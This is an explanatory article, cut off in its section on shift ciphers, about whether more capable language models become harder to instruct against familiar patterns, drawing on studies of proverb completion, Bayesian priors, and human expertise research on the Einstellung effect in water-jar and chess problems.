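# Do more capable AI models become harder to instruct against familiar patterns?

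## How language models acquire familiar patterns and receive instructions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give a familiar answer to a request that calls for a different one. In an example from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The right reply is "heavy", but a model may well write "fonder", as in the proverb.

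McKenzie and colleagues trace this kind of conflict to two sources of information, the text the model learned from and the prompt. Here they suggest different words. A more capable model usually knows the proverb better and also follows requests better, so it is not obvious whether such failures should become more or less common as models improve.

### From frequent text to probable answers

A language model takes in the start of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "I wrote a", to use an example from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, a good model gives "letter" and "book" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. To write a reply, the program draws a word from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one.)

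The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word at each position in a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the word that came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable in future. The long first stage of training, called pretraining, consists of this next-word prediction. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that modern models train on trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. A sentence that appears thousands of times in the data shifts the parameters in much the same direction each time. Barolo writes that patterns overrepresented in the training data also become overrepresented in the output.

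A familiar pattern is a phrase, fact, rule, solution or way of answering that a model produces by default because it appeared so often in training. Idioms are the simplest kind. Someone who knew English but not the idiom might finish "crying over spilt" with "wine", "water" or "juice", because knowing that the word is "milk" requires remembering the idiom. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) collected 814 idioms and measured the probability that two early families of models, GPT-2 and BERT, gave to the last word. The average was above 0.6 for idioms that a model had memorised and about 0.2 for short passages from Wikipedia. Part of that gap arises because an ordinary sentence can continue in many acceptable ways and an idiom in only one. The habit forms for the same reason, since the training text hardly ever contains an alternative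 ending for the idiom.

Haviv and colleagues assumed natural contexts and excluded any contrived to change the ending. An instruction to finish with "heavy" is such a context, so it helps to separate what the model would write anyway from what the instruction adds. The prior is the probability a model gives to an answer without that particular instruction. Given only "Absence makes the heart grow", a model that has memorized the proverb puts most of its probability on "fonder".

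The same process also produces much of what makes models useful. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can learn to summarise by predicting what comes after "In summary", and to add by predicting what comes after "17 + 34 =". Text on the web also includes requests followed by replies that comply with them, so the pretraining that teaches a model familiar patterns also gives it some practice in following instructions, which it needs to override those patterns.

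### What post-training adds

Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, because both are plausible next lines on a web page. Post-training is the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, behave as an assistant and reason. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, divides it into three kinds:

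- In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good replies.
- In preference tuning, people compare replies and a second model typically learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model towards replies that score well with this learned judge.
- In training with verifiable rewards, a program checks the reply, for instance by running a test on computer code or matching a number against the known answer, and training reinforces the replies that pass.

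Developers use this last kind to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

After post-training, a model still knows familiar patterns such as the ending of a proverb. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that preference tuning usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, which limits how far the new training changes the earlier probabilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal features still represent similar concepts after post-training. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that pretraining shapes a model more than instruction training does because it lasts much longer, though their analysis did not cover instruction training.

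Language models are still trained in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training to turn the model into an assistant.

### What an instruction changes

An instruction is the part of a prompt that specifies what answer the user wants. It changes the text from which the model predicts, but not the model's parameters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts learning from the prompt with learning "in weights", which happens only during training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method for getting a rudimentary assistant from a base model, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant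 before the user's request. The model still predicted the next words as before, but after these examples the most likely next words were another helpful reply.

At Google Research, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what this amounts to inside the network. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, an attention layer first gathers information from the surrounding text into a list of numbers. A matrix of weights $W$ then multiplies that list. Call the list $a$ when the instruction is absent and $a + d$ when it is present, so that $d$ is the instruction's contribution. With the instruction, the network computes $W(a + d)$. It would get the same result without the instruction if $W$ became $W + \Delta W$, where

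$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

because multiplying this $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives exactly $Wd$, the missing part. (The full proof extends to stacks of many layers.) The computer never carries out this edit. It is an equivalent calculation, but it gives a precise meaning to a loose idea: an instruction works like a small temporary change to the weights, which lasts only as long as the instruction is in the text. The next conversation starts from the same $W$, with "fonder" as probable as it ever was.

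How far the probabilities move depends on the instruction and the prior together. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show why. Applied to the proverb, with the opening words as given throughout, the rule reads

$$\frac{P(\text{heavy}\mid\text{instruction})}{P(\text{fonder}\mid\text{instruction})} = \frac{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{heavy})}{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{fonder})} \times \frac{P(\text{heavy})}{P(\text{fonder})}$$

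The last fraction is the ratio of the priors, and it is tiny. The fraction before it measures how strongly the instruction favours "heavy", which is how much more often a text ending in "heavy" would contain such a request than a text ending in "fonder" would. With perfect estimates, this fraction would be enormous, because a request for "heavy" hardly ever precedes a reply of "fonder", and the priors would stop mattering. Real models' estimates are imperfect and leave the wrong answer some likelihood, so a large enough prior can make the model choose it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more generally that models should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

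The formula describes how a model's outputs should behave but gives little information about the steps that produce them. The model need not compute the two fractions separately.

### Four meanings of "more capable"

Capability usually means how well a model does on ordinary tasks. Developers can raise it in at least four ways, and there is no reason to expect all of them to affect the two fractions equally.

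Researchers often use "scale" to mean both adding parameters, which gives a model more room to store patterns, and training it on more text with more computing power. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, call a model larger when it has had more training compute, whether that went into extra parameters or extra data. They also warn that model families differ in their ratio of size to data, so comparing models from different families by compute can be misleading.

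More post-training can make a model more useful to someone giving instructions without adding parameters. The standard example is InstructGPT, a set of models from 2022 that OpenAI trained with human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that people preferred InstructGPT's answers on instruction-following tasks to those of much larger base models.

The same model can spend different amounts of time reasoning. The June 2026 article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. A model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own chain of thought. If it first writes that the last word must be "heavy", its final prediction is based partly on that reminder. If its chain of thought begins by reciting the proverb, the text it predicts from also includes "fonder".

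Studies vary different items on this list. McKenzie and colleagues compared models of increasing scale within a family, and included some series with instruction training and some without. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, a study of Italian proverbs, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) paired reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same developer. One pair was Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode, which comes close to changing reasoning time alone. Another was GPT-4o and o3, which are separate OpenAI models with different training. Some of the reasoning models had a budget of 2,000 tokens for their chain of thought, and others had no limit.

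Two studies can therefore report opposite trends and both be right, if one added parameters to base models and the other gave a post-trained model more reasoning time. Comparisons between successive commercial models are the hardest to interpret, because a new release may change model size, post-training and reasoning time all at once, and outsiders often cannot tell which change caused a difference. Mensa and colleagues, for example, list the parameter counts of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models they tested as "undisclosed".

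### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that stronger knowledge makes habits harder to override. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it assigns the usual ending of a proverb a probability nearer to one and every other ending a probability nearer to zero. McKenzie and colleagues hypothesize that larger models may rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that when the wrong answer is the more probable text, greater confidence can lead a larger model to choose it consistently.

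The other prediction is that models that understand instructions better can override habits more easily. A better predictor of text should also be better at predicting what follows a request, and a request for an unusual ending is good evidence that one is coming. Post-training then rewards compliance directly. A small model may write "fonder" because the request barely affected its prediction, and on this view, making the model larger removes that cause. Entrenchment is a different failure, in which the model understands the instruction and could follow it but doesn't.

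Under both predictions, the prior on "fonder" may rise. They differ on whether the effect of the instruction rises faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small model, without any instruction, gives "fonder" a probability of 0.9 and "heavy" 0.001. The prior favours "fonder" by 900 to 1. If the instruction favours "heavy" by 3,000 to 1, then "heavy", the right word, becomes a little over 3 times as likely as "fonder". Now suppose a larger model gives "fonder" 0.99 and "heavy" 0.0001, a prior of 9,900 to 1. If the instruction favours "heavy" by 6,000 to 1, twice as much as in the small model, "fonder" is still more likely. If the instruction favours "heavy" by 100,000 to 1, "heavy" is about 10 times as likely as "fonder", a wider margin than in the small model.

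The balance could also shift more than once as models grow. McKenzie and colleagues describe a possible sequence for tasks that contain an easier, similar task. The smallest models can do neither task and answer roughly at random. Larger models can do the easier task and confidently give its answer, which is wrong for the task in the prompt. Even larger models might do the task in the prompt. If altered proverbs follow this sequence, with plain completion as the easier task, the first prediction would hold for mid-sized models and the second for the largest. A study that covered only part of this size range would find evidence for only one of them.

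## When expertise makes people inflexible, and when it does not

Psychologists have predicted both that expertise makes people less flexible and that it makes them more flexible. One tradition holds that practice makes a method automatic, so a person can hardly stop it once a familiar cue triggers it. Another holds that experts learn more methods and notice finer details, so they should adapt better. Experiments on people cannot settle what happens in language models, but the better experiments show how to distinguish inflexibility from ignorance.

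### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to imagine three unmarked jars and work out how to measure a given amount of water with them. In the first problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100. Filling B and then filling A from B leaves 106 units in B. Filling C from B twice removes 6 more and leaves 100. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves the next four problems.

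The sixth problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The practised method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. So does filling A and pouring off C once, because 23 − 3 = 20. The eighth problem looks much like the others, but only the short method solves it. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, reprint Luchins's full set, and three of the problems show the design:

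| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 6 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, report that over 80% of the participants missed the short method on the problems that allowed both. This is weak evidence of inflexibility, because they already had a method that worked. On the problem that required the short method, however, 64% of the participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group who had not first practised the long method on five problems. This is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps a person from finding a better one. Luchins named it with a German word that psychologists translate as "mental set".

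Luchins also remarked, without systematic evidence, that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance*, tested this by giving 81 students 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems each. One theory predicted that flexibility would fall at first and then recover, because a fully automatic method leaves the mind free to reflect on the task. Flexibility fell but did not recover. Among students with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it, compared with 27% after 5 practice problems and 7% after 40.

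On the problem that required the short method, every student who had done 5 or 10 practice problems succeeded, but the success rate fell to 75% after 20 and 43% after 40. Luchins had found a 64% failure rate after the classic five problems, whereas here there were no failures after five. The groups were small, and the size of the effect clearly depends on who takes part and how. Still, more repetition of a single method fairly consistently made people less likely to abandon it.

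General ability did not protect people either. Sovansky and Ohlsson gave the jar problems to 67 students and measured their working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a short time. Students with greater capacity tended to use the short method less (a correlation of −0.28). They suggest that these students could carry the long method in their heads from one problem to the next, while the others had to look at the numbers afresh each time. The correlation is modest, and a direct comparison of the high and low groups found no significant difference, but a useful ability may have made a habit easier to keep.

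### A chess version of the experiment

People who have solved five practice problems are not experts, and the effect might disappear in people who know a subject deeply. Chess is useful for testing this because players' ratings reflect their results against opponents of known strength. Most of the chess world uses the Elo scale, which has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points. Candidate Masters are about three standard deviations above the mean, Masters about four, International Masters about five, and Grand Masters higher still.

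The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted the jar design to chess in 1990. His experiments, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, used the smothered mate, which young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the king's only escape square, then checkmates with a knight. Saariluoma had 12 players solve four problems with this sequence, then showed them a position where it still worked but two shorter solutions existed. Ten of the players missed both shorter solutions.

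Next, half the players practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they returned to the same position, they found the solution they had just practised and overlooked the other, which suggests that practice had replaced one mental set with another.

A further experiment removed the familiar solution instead of adding practice. Six players saw problems with a familiar good solution and a less familiar best one, and they chose the best one only 11% of the time. Six matched players saw nearly the same problems, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution failed, and they chose the best one 69% of the time. Players at this level were evidently able to find the best solution.

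Saariluoma's design left some doubts because he asked for checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged a second look, and did not check whether each player who missed the shorter solution could have found it. Most of his players were also fairly weak, and the few strong ones behaved differently. A master avoided the set on the first showing, and a grandmaster saw both alternatives.

### Three moves or five

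Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used two nearly identical chess positions in their first experiment. In the two-solution position, White can force a familiar smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. Both mates begin with the same queen check and diverge at White's second move. In the one-solution position, a black bishop stands on a different square and guards the square White's knight needs for the smothered mate, so only the three-move mate works.

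The experimenters asked 34 experts to find the shortest win in the two-solution position, thinking aloud and with unlimited time. They gave no practice problems, since every strong player already knows the smothered mate. Experts who missed the three-move mate then saw the one-solution position. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the one-solution position, to show how hard the three-move mate was to find by itself.

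| Group | Standard deviations above the mean | Players | Found the three-move mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
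| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert who had missed the three-move mate found it once the bishop had moved, so they hadn't missed it through lack of knowledge. To measure the loss, Bilalić and colleagues compared experts who faced the distraction with weaker players who did not. International Masters did about as well as Class A players, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters the same as Class C players. The groups in each pair were three standard deviations apart in skill, so the weaker player would have almost no chance of winning a game against the stronger one. The last pair is poor evidence because both groups scored zero, which doesn't show how large the loss was, but a second experiment with other positions produced a similar figure.

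Among these experts, the stronger players showed less of the effect. Each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the shorter mate by 3.67. The curve Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results gives a typical Grand Master a 64% chance of finding it, an International Master 32%, a Master 12% and a Candidate Master 1%. The success of all six Grand Masters may therefore be partly luck, but the trend covers the whole range of skill.

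A familiar answer can block a better one only if the person is good enough to find the better one. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the two-solution position to some players below Candidate Master, and all of them failed to find the three-move mate. Average players miss that mate even when there is no familiar solution, because it is too hard for them. Candidate Masters can find it, and miss it only when the smothered mate is also available. If the Einstellung effect is the gap in performance between positions with and without the smothered mate, it is zero for average players, greatest for Candidate Masters and small again for the top players.

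Other experts did not expect this. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 players with an average rating of 2231 and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. The players guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, and one objected that "No Master would miss" it. The actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%.

All the players, including the unsuccessful ones, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The Grand Masters found it in a median of 7 seconds. The players who never found it searched for 8 or 9 seconds before giving up, about as long as the successful players below Grand Master took to find it.

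### Other positions and an easier problem

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, and the two solutions in that position differ only from the second move. The second experiment used five positions that were more ordinary, in which the familiar and best solutions differed from the first move, and simply asked players to find the best move within five minutes. In one, a knight check wins material, but a queen sacrifice forces checkmate two moves later. Thirty-six new experts took part, 12 in each of three groups. On the four harder positions, International and Grand Masters together found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed a best move found it after the experimenters removed the familiar one.

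The fifth position was easier. All 36 experts found its best move despite the familiar alternative, but fewer than half of the Class C players did. On this easier problem, the effect appeared among average players instead of experts. Whether an expert looks inflexible therefore depends on how hard the better solution is for that person.

The best players often did not face the temptation, because they knew the unusual moves well enough to see them at once. The strongest group saw the best move immediately in 50% of cases, the Masters in 25% and the Candidate Masters in 9%. But the strongest group also did better when the best move did not come to mind at once. On the three positions where some players saw it immediately, the strongest group found it later in 11 of the 12 remaining cases, the Masters in 13 of 24 and the Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

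### A plan that players had learned to reject

Both of those experiments concern a familiar solution that players accept too readily, while the third experiment concerns a familiar reason to reject one. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 specialists in a particular chess opening three positions from it. In the first position, Black's well-known plan of advancing a pawn works. In the second, a white bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as specialists know. All 12 solved both positions. In the third position, the bishop is still on that square, but the pawn advance is right again because a white knight has also moved and can no longer reach the square from which it would stop the plan.

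Four of the five Grand Masters found it. The fifth failed, as did all four Masters and all three Candidate Masters. Most players mentioned the advance and then dismissed it. The successful players did too at first, but they disliked their other options, went back to examine the plan in more detail, and noticed what the knight's new position had changed.

Twelve players is a small sample, and Grand Masters may differ from Masters in more than their knowledge, because they reached that level through long selection, not random assignment. The third experiment also cannot show that the strongest players are more flexible in general. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the players' flexibility to knowledge, since a player who judges a position more accurately has better grounds to reconsider a habitual answer.

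### Retrieval, then search

Bilalić and colleagues propose a two-stage process to explain all three experiments. First, the player sees the position and recalls a solution from memory. Through years of play, players learn to associate common patterns on the board with the moves that usually suit them. A solution that has come up in many settings has many such associations, so it comes to mind first and without effort. The player then searches briefly for something better, again relying on memory for candidate moves and for judgements of where they lead.

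Better players are more likely to retrieve the best move at once, and if they do not, they are more likely to find it in the few seconds of search that follow. When the smothered mate was removed, International Masters took 23 seconds on average to find the three-move mate. Candidate Masters also know this mate, but they took 120 seconds on average, and a player who already has a winning line rarely keeps looking that long.

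In the second experiment, the strongest players often saw the rare solution before the common one. This also counts against the simplest theories of habit. One such theory holds that each past use of a solution leaves a separate trace in memory, and that the traces compete to be retrieved. A common solution has more traces, so it should nearly always come to mind first, however skilled the player. Bilalić and colleagues think that the strongest players store many finely distinguished patterns, so a small detail of the position can bring a rare move to mind directly. If so, greater knowledge strengthens the usual response but also makes the player better at noticing when it doesn't fit.

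### Where the players looked

To see what goes wrong during the search, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded the eye movements of expert players in a companion study, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), and returned to the results in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). Some squares on the board matter only for the smothered mate and others only for the three-move mate, so the time a player spends looking at each set roughly indicates which solution the player is attending to.

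One group of Candidate Masters saw the two-solution position. All of them found the smothered mate and said they were now looking for something shorter, but their eyes kept returning to the squares the smothered mate required, and they spent little time on the others. None found the shorter mate. Candidate Masters who saw the one-solution position divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the right squares shortly before announcing the answer, and all of them found the shorter mate.

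Bilalić and colleagues infer from this that a familiar situation activates a schema, an organised body of knowledge about how to deal with it. The schema steers attention to whatever is relevant to it, so what the player sees next fits the first idea, and the search meant to test that idea confirms it. Sincere effort does not help much, because the player does not notice the bias. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a player who insisted that it must have been a different position when he learned that the short mate had been available all along.

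The effect also lasted after the familiar solution was removed. Experts who had already struggled with the two-solution position needed 78 seconds to solve the one-solution position, even though they knew the board better than comparable experts who had not seen the first position and needed only 37.

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested how players respond when a familiar move is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players ("novices") in four positions that each seemed to contain a known checkmate that didn't actually work. In the first position, the tempting move was still good, though second-best, and 8 experts and 8 novices chose it. In the other three, it was a blunder, and every expert and most of the novices avoided it.

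The eye movements fit the earlier account. Experts and novices who chose the second-best move kept looking at that corner of the board throughout. The nine other experts, who all found a best move, gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices looked away from it over time. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that working out a blunder's consequences shows the player that the idea fails, which gives them a reason to search again. A move that works well enough doesn't give them that reason.

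The equal numbers of experts and novices who chose the second-best move do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that skill protects, because they come from a single position and measure how many players chose the familiar move, not how many found the best one. The protection from feedback is also limited. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move leads to a forced loss, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters and 75% of International and Grand Masters found the best move. Feedback helps only when players can see that the familiar move is a blunder, which is sometimes difficult.

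### When the rules or the task change

The rules stay the same in all of these chess experiments, but the best-known evidence that expertise does harm comes from experiments that change something about the task. Much of that evidence reaches general readers through the summary in *Inflexibility of Experts*. In work from 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had experienced and novice bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted the experts more than the novices, while changes to its appearance disrupted the novices more. The experts lost some of their advantage but still played the altered game better overall.

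Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as mental set*, from 1998, used the Remote Associates Test, a puzzle in which people look for a word that connects several others. People who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles whose words suggested a wrong answer to anyone who knew the game. Wiley also reviews evidence that people with expertise in physics or music overestimated how well they had understood texts in their own field, even though they understood them better than others did. The chess experts who overrated their peers made a similar mistake.

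Bilalić and colleagues object that the experiments don't show that experts are inflexible, because the experimenters tested people outside their expertise. Bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert. Knowing baseball makes a person good at a baseball quiz, but the puzzles were designed to make that knowledge misleading. The objection is fair if the question is whether experts do their own job rigidly. It has less force if the question is whether old knowledge interferes with new instructions, since a player following altered rules faces that interference even if the result counts as a new game.

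Some evidence also comes from within a profession. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) describes three experiments with tax students and experienced tax practitioners. New rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning and lowered their performance, while the students learned quickly and improved. Tax rules also change in real life, so it is hard to argue that the task was outside the practitioners' field.

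### The waitresses and bartenders

In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) report that experienced waitresses and bartenders did worse than housewives and bus drivers at drawing the water level in a tilted glass. Water in a glass at rest stays level however the glass is tilted, but many adults draw it at a slant. The study tested 120 people in Munich, in six groups of 20, using a drawing of a glass tilted by 50 degrees. A line within 5 degrees of horizontal counted as correct. Of the waitresses and bartenders, who all had at least five years of experience, 32.5% drew it correctly, compared with 52.5% of the housewives and bus drivers.

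Hecht and Proffitt argued that people who carry drinks for a living watch the liquid in relation to the rim to avoid spilling it. This habit leads them to judge the surface relative to the glass rather than the ground, so a tilted glass biases their judgement in the direction of its tilt. The waitresses with more years in the job made larger errors.

The detailed counts make the case look weaker. Five of 20 waitresses were right, compared with 6 of 20 housewives. Almost the whole gap comes from the men, with 8 of 20 bartenders right and 15 of 20 bus drivers. Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1997) repeated the comparison in North America with tighter controls and found the reverse, with bartenders, waiters and waitresses more accurate than people in other jobs.

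In February 2026, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues reported a much larger test in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*. They recruited 407 people in Germany, many during Munich's Oktoberfest, and registered their plan before collecting data. After exclusions, 59% of the servers and bartenders and 51% of the comparison group were correct. Their average errors were 9.2 and 9.5 degrees respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tenney and colleagues calculate that the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed.

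Their comparison group was not ideal, since they reached few bus drivers and 153 of its 170 members were students. But in the original study, 29 of 40 students answered correctly, compared with 13 of 40 waitresses and bartenders, so a mostly student group should still have shown the gap if it were real. The claim that pouring drinks damages people's judgement of water levels no longer has good support, but it has been widely repeated. Tenney and colleagues list several papers that cite it as evidence that experience can do harm and omit the contrary result from 1997.

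### Cognitive entrenchment

The best-known theory of expert inflexibility comes from one of the papers on that list, Dane's *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010). It defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, meaning their organised knowledge of a field. As Trinh summarises the process, people's schemas become larger, more detailed, more accurate and more closely connected as they gain expertise. Constant use also makes the schemas more stable, until the expert settles on one best way of working and finds it hard to think outside it.

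The chess researchers agree with Dane that an expert's knowledge becomes richer and more detailed. They emphasise that detail helps a person tell similar cases apart, while Dane emphasises that connected and well-used knowledge is hard to revise. Both could be true of one person. A Grand Master might be excellent at telling positions apart and still struggle if the rules for moving the knight changed.

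Dane does not regard the trade-off as inevitable. He proposes that entrenchment depends on two things besides expertise:

- **The task environment.** An expert whose field keeps presenting new conditions has to keep revising, so the schemas stay looser than those of someone who meets the same cases every day.
- **The focus of attention.** An expert who also gives attention to tasks outside the field is less likely to treat its usual assumptions as the only ones.

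Chess partly meets the first condition. Its rules never change, but after the opening moves a player meets positions that are new in detail, and a strong opponent will exploit a habitual move that doesn't suit the position. On Dane's account, chess players should therefore be less entrenched than people in more repetitive work. The chess results are consistent with this but don't test it, because the experiments included no experts from a static field for comparison. As of 2019, Trinh could find no study that had tested either condition.

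The type of practice may matter as much as the amount. Psychologists often distinguish routine expertise, which is speed and accuracy on familiar tasks, from adaptive expertise, which includes the ability to change a method when conditions change. Trinh cites a related argument by the psychologist Anders Ericsson that once a skill becomes automatic, people lose conscious control of its steps and their performance levels off. In his account, people who keep improving resist this by seeking out difficult cases and feedback. Crooks and McNeil's students, by contrast, solved up to 40 problems by one method before they met a case in which it failed, and by then they found it hard to switch methods. Ericsson's evidence comes mostly from sport and music, so applying it to knowledge work is partly a guess.

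Trinh adds a motive that neither Dane's theory nor the chess experiments cover. People expect experts to be right, so an expert who wants to protect a reputation may avoid trying anything new. In a small sample of healthcare professionals, Trinh found that among those who rated themselves as very humble, the more expert people seemed more flexible to others. Among those with little humility, pressure to perform was associated with less flexibility. This motive would not explain the Candidate Masters' rigidity, because they searched in earnest and had nothing to lose by finding a shorter mate. It may explain some of the rigidity at work, where an expert can understand a new instruction and still have reasons not to follow it.

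## What entrenchment would mean in a model, and how to measure it

In the chess experiments, moving one bishop was enough to separate players who could not find the shorter mate from players whom the familiar one had blocked. A model that writes "fonder" when the user asked for "heavy" needs a similar test, because the wrong word alone does not reveal what went wrong. A model is entrenched on an item if four things are true:

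- The instruction rules out the familiar answer.
- The model understood the instruction.
- The model is able to carry it out.
- The model gives the familiar answer anyway.

Researchers have to establish that a model understands an instruction and is able to follow it separately from whether it does follow it. Otherwise a sceptic could say that any model that failed hadn't really understood, which would make entrenchment impossible by definition. Entrenchment is clearly possible in people, as the Stroop test, which dates from 1935, shows. A person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink. People understand the task and can say "blue", but the written word slows them down, and they sometimes say "red" instead.

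For a model, "understood" has to mean something visible in its behaviour, such as a correct answer to a question about the rule. "Able" means the model can do what the instruction asks when no familiar answer competes. For example, if it can end a newly invented sentence with "heavy" on request, it is able to do what the proverb prompt asks.

### Failures that look like entrenchment

A model can understand a rule and still lack the skill to apply it. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models made-up rules for tasks on a computer or with a simulated robot, such as which letter case to use in a notification or where to stack objects. Before acting, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right rule for 97% of the computer tasks and 98% of the robot tasks, but completed only 58% of the computer runs and 20% of the robot runs. Most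 of the robot failures probably have little to do with habit, since precise arm movements are difficult under any rule.

The design offers a better clue, because each task had three versions with the same goal but different rules, and a fixed habit could satisfy the rules of at most one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49%, 49% and 76% of the computer tasks in the three versions, but on only 38% in all three. Liu and colleagues think the success rates may differ partly because some versions' rules agree more with the model's priors, and partly because of cues in the environment.

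Misreading is another possibility. A model may overlook one line in a long prompt, or take "end with heavy" as a request for a sad ending. It may also have good reason to read a prompt differently than the tester intended. If a sentence describes a cocktail blending a bartender, a sensible reader may assume the writer mixed up the words. Psychologists call this rational inference, and *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found signs of it in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini. Some models in that study understood an implausible sentence when it came alone but misread it when they also had to do arithmetic. A model's ability to understand a sentence can therefore depend on what else it is doing, so a fair control has to be as demanding as the test.

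A refusal is also different, because the model openly declines instead of giving the usual answer. *Absurd World* (2026) cites earlier work on models that state a rule correctly and then break it, and on models that depart from a task because of their safety training. A tester who counts every departure as a failure to follow instructions will mix these two problems.

Developers also want models to hold firm on some things, such as honesty, which complicates tests that ask for wrong answers. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to pick an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to solve a sum and return twice the answer. A model might resist the first two requests because they ask for something false, although giving a false answer on request deceives nobody. Doubling a number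 involves no falsehood, so a failure there is easier to attribute to habit.

Finally, an instruction may be new without contradicting any habit. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a version of the Stroop test around this difference. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest", and the familiar one is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with no strong associations in this test, such as "class", so the definition is still new but doesn't compete with an old one.

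Wang scored each prompt by the natural log of the ratio between the probability of "forest" and the probability of "hospital". For a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the score was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The model therefore favored the right answer both times, at odds of roughly 19 million to 1 and 3,000 to 1. The old meaning of "doctor" interfered but didn't change the answer. All 11 models in the study showed this interference on average, so a prior can interfere with an instruction even when a model is far from entrenched.

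### Tasks with only one right answer

Failures are harder to excuse with a cipher than with word meanings, which are at least a matter of convention. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding it only requires counting back the same number of places, so it should not matter whether the hidden message is good English.

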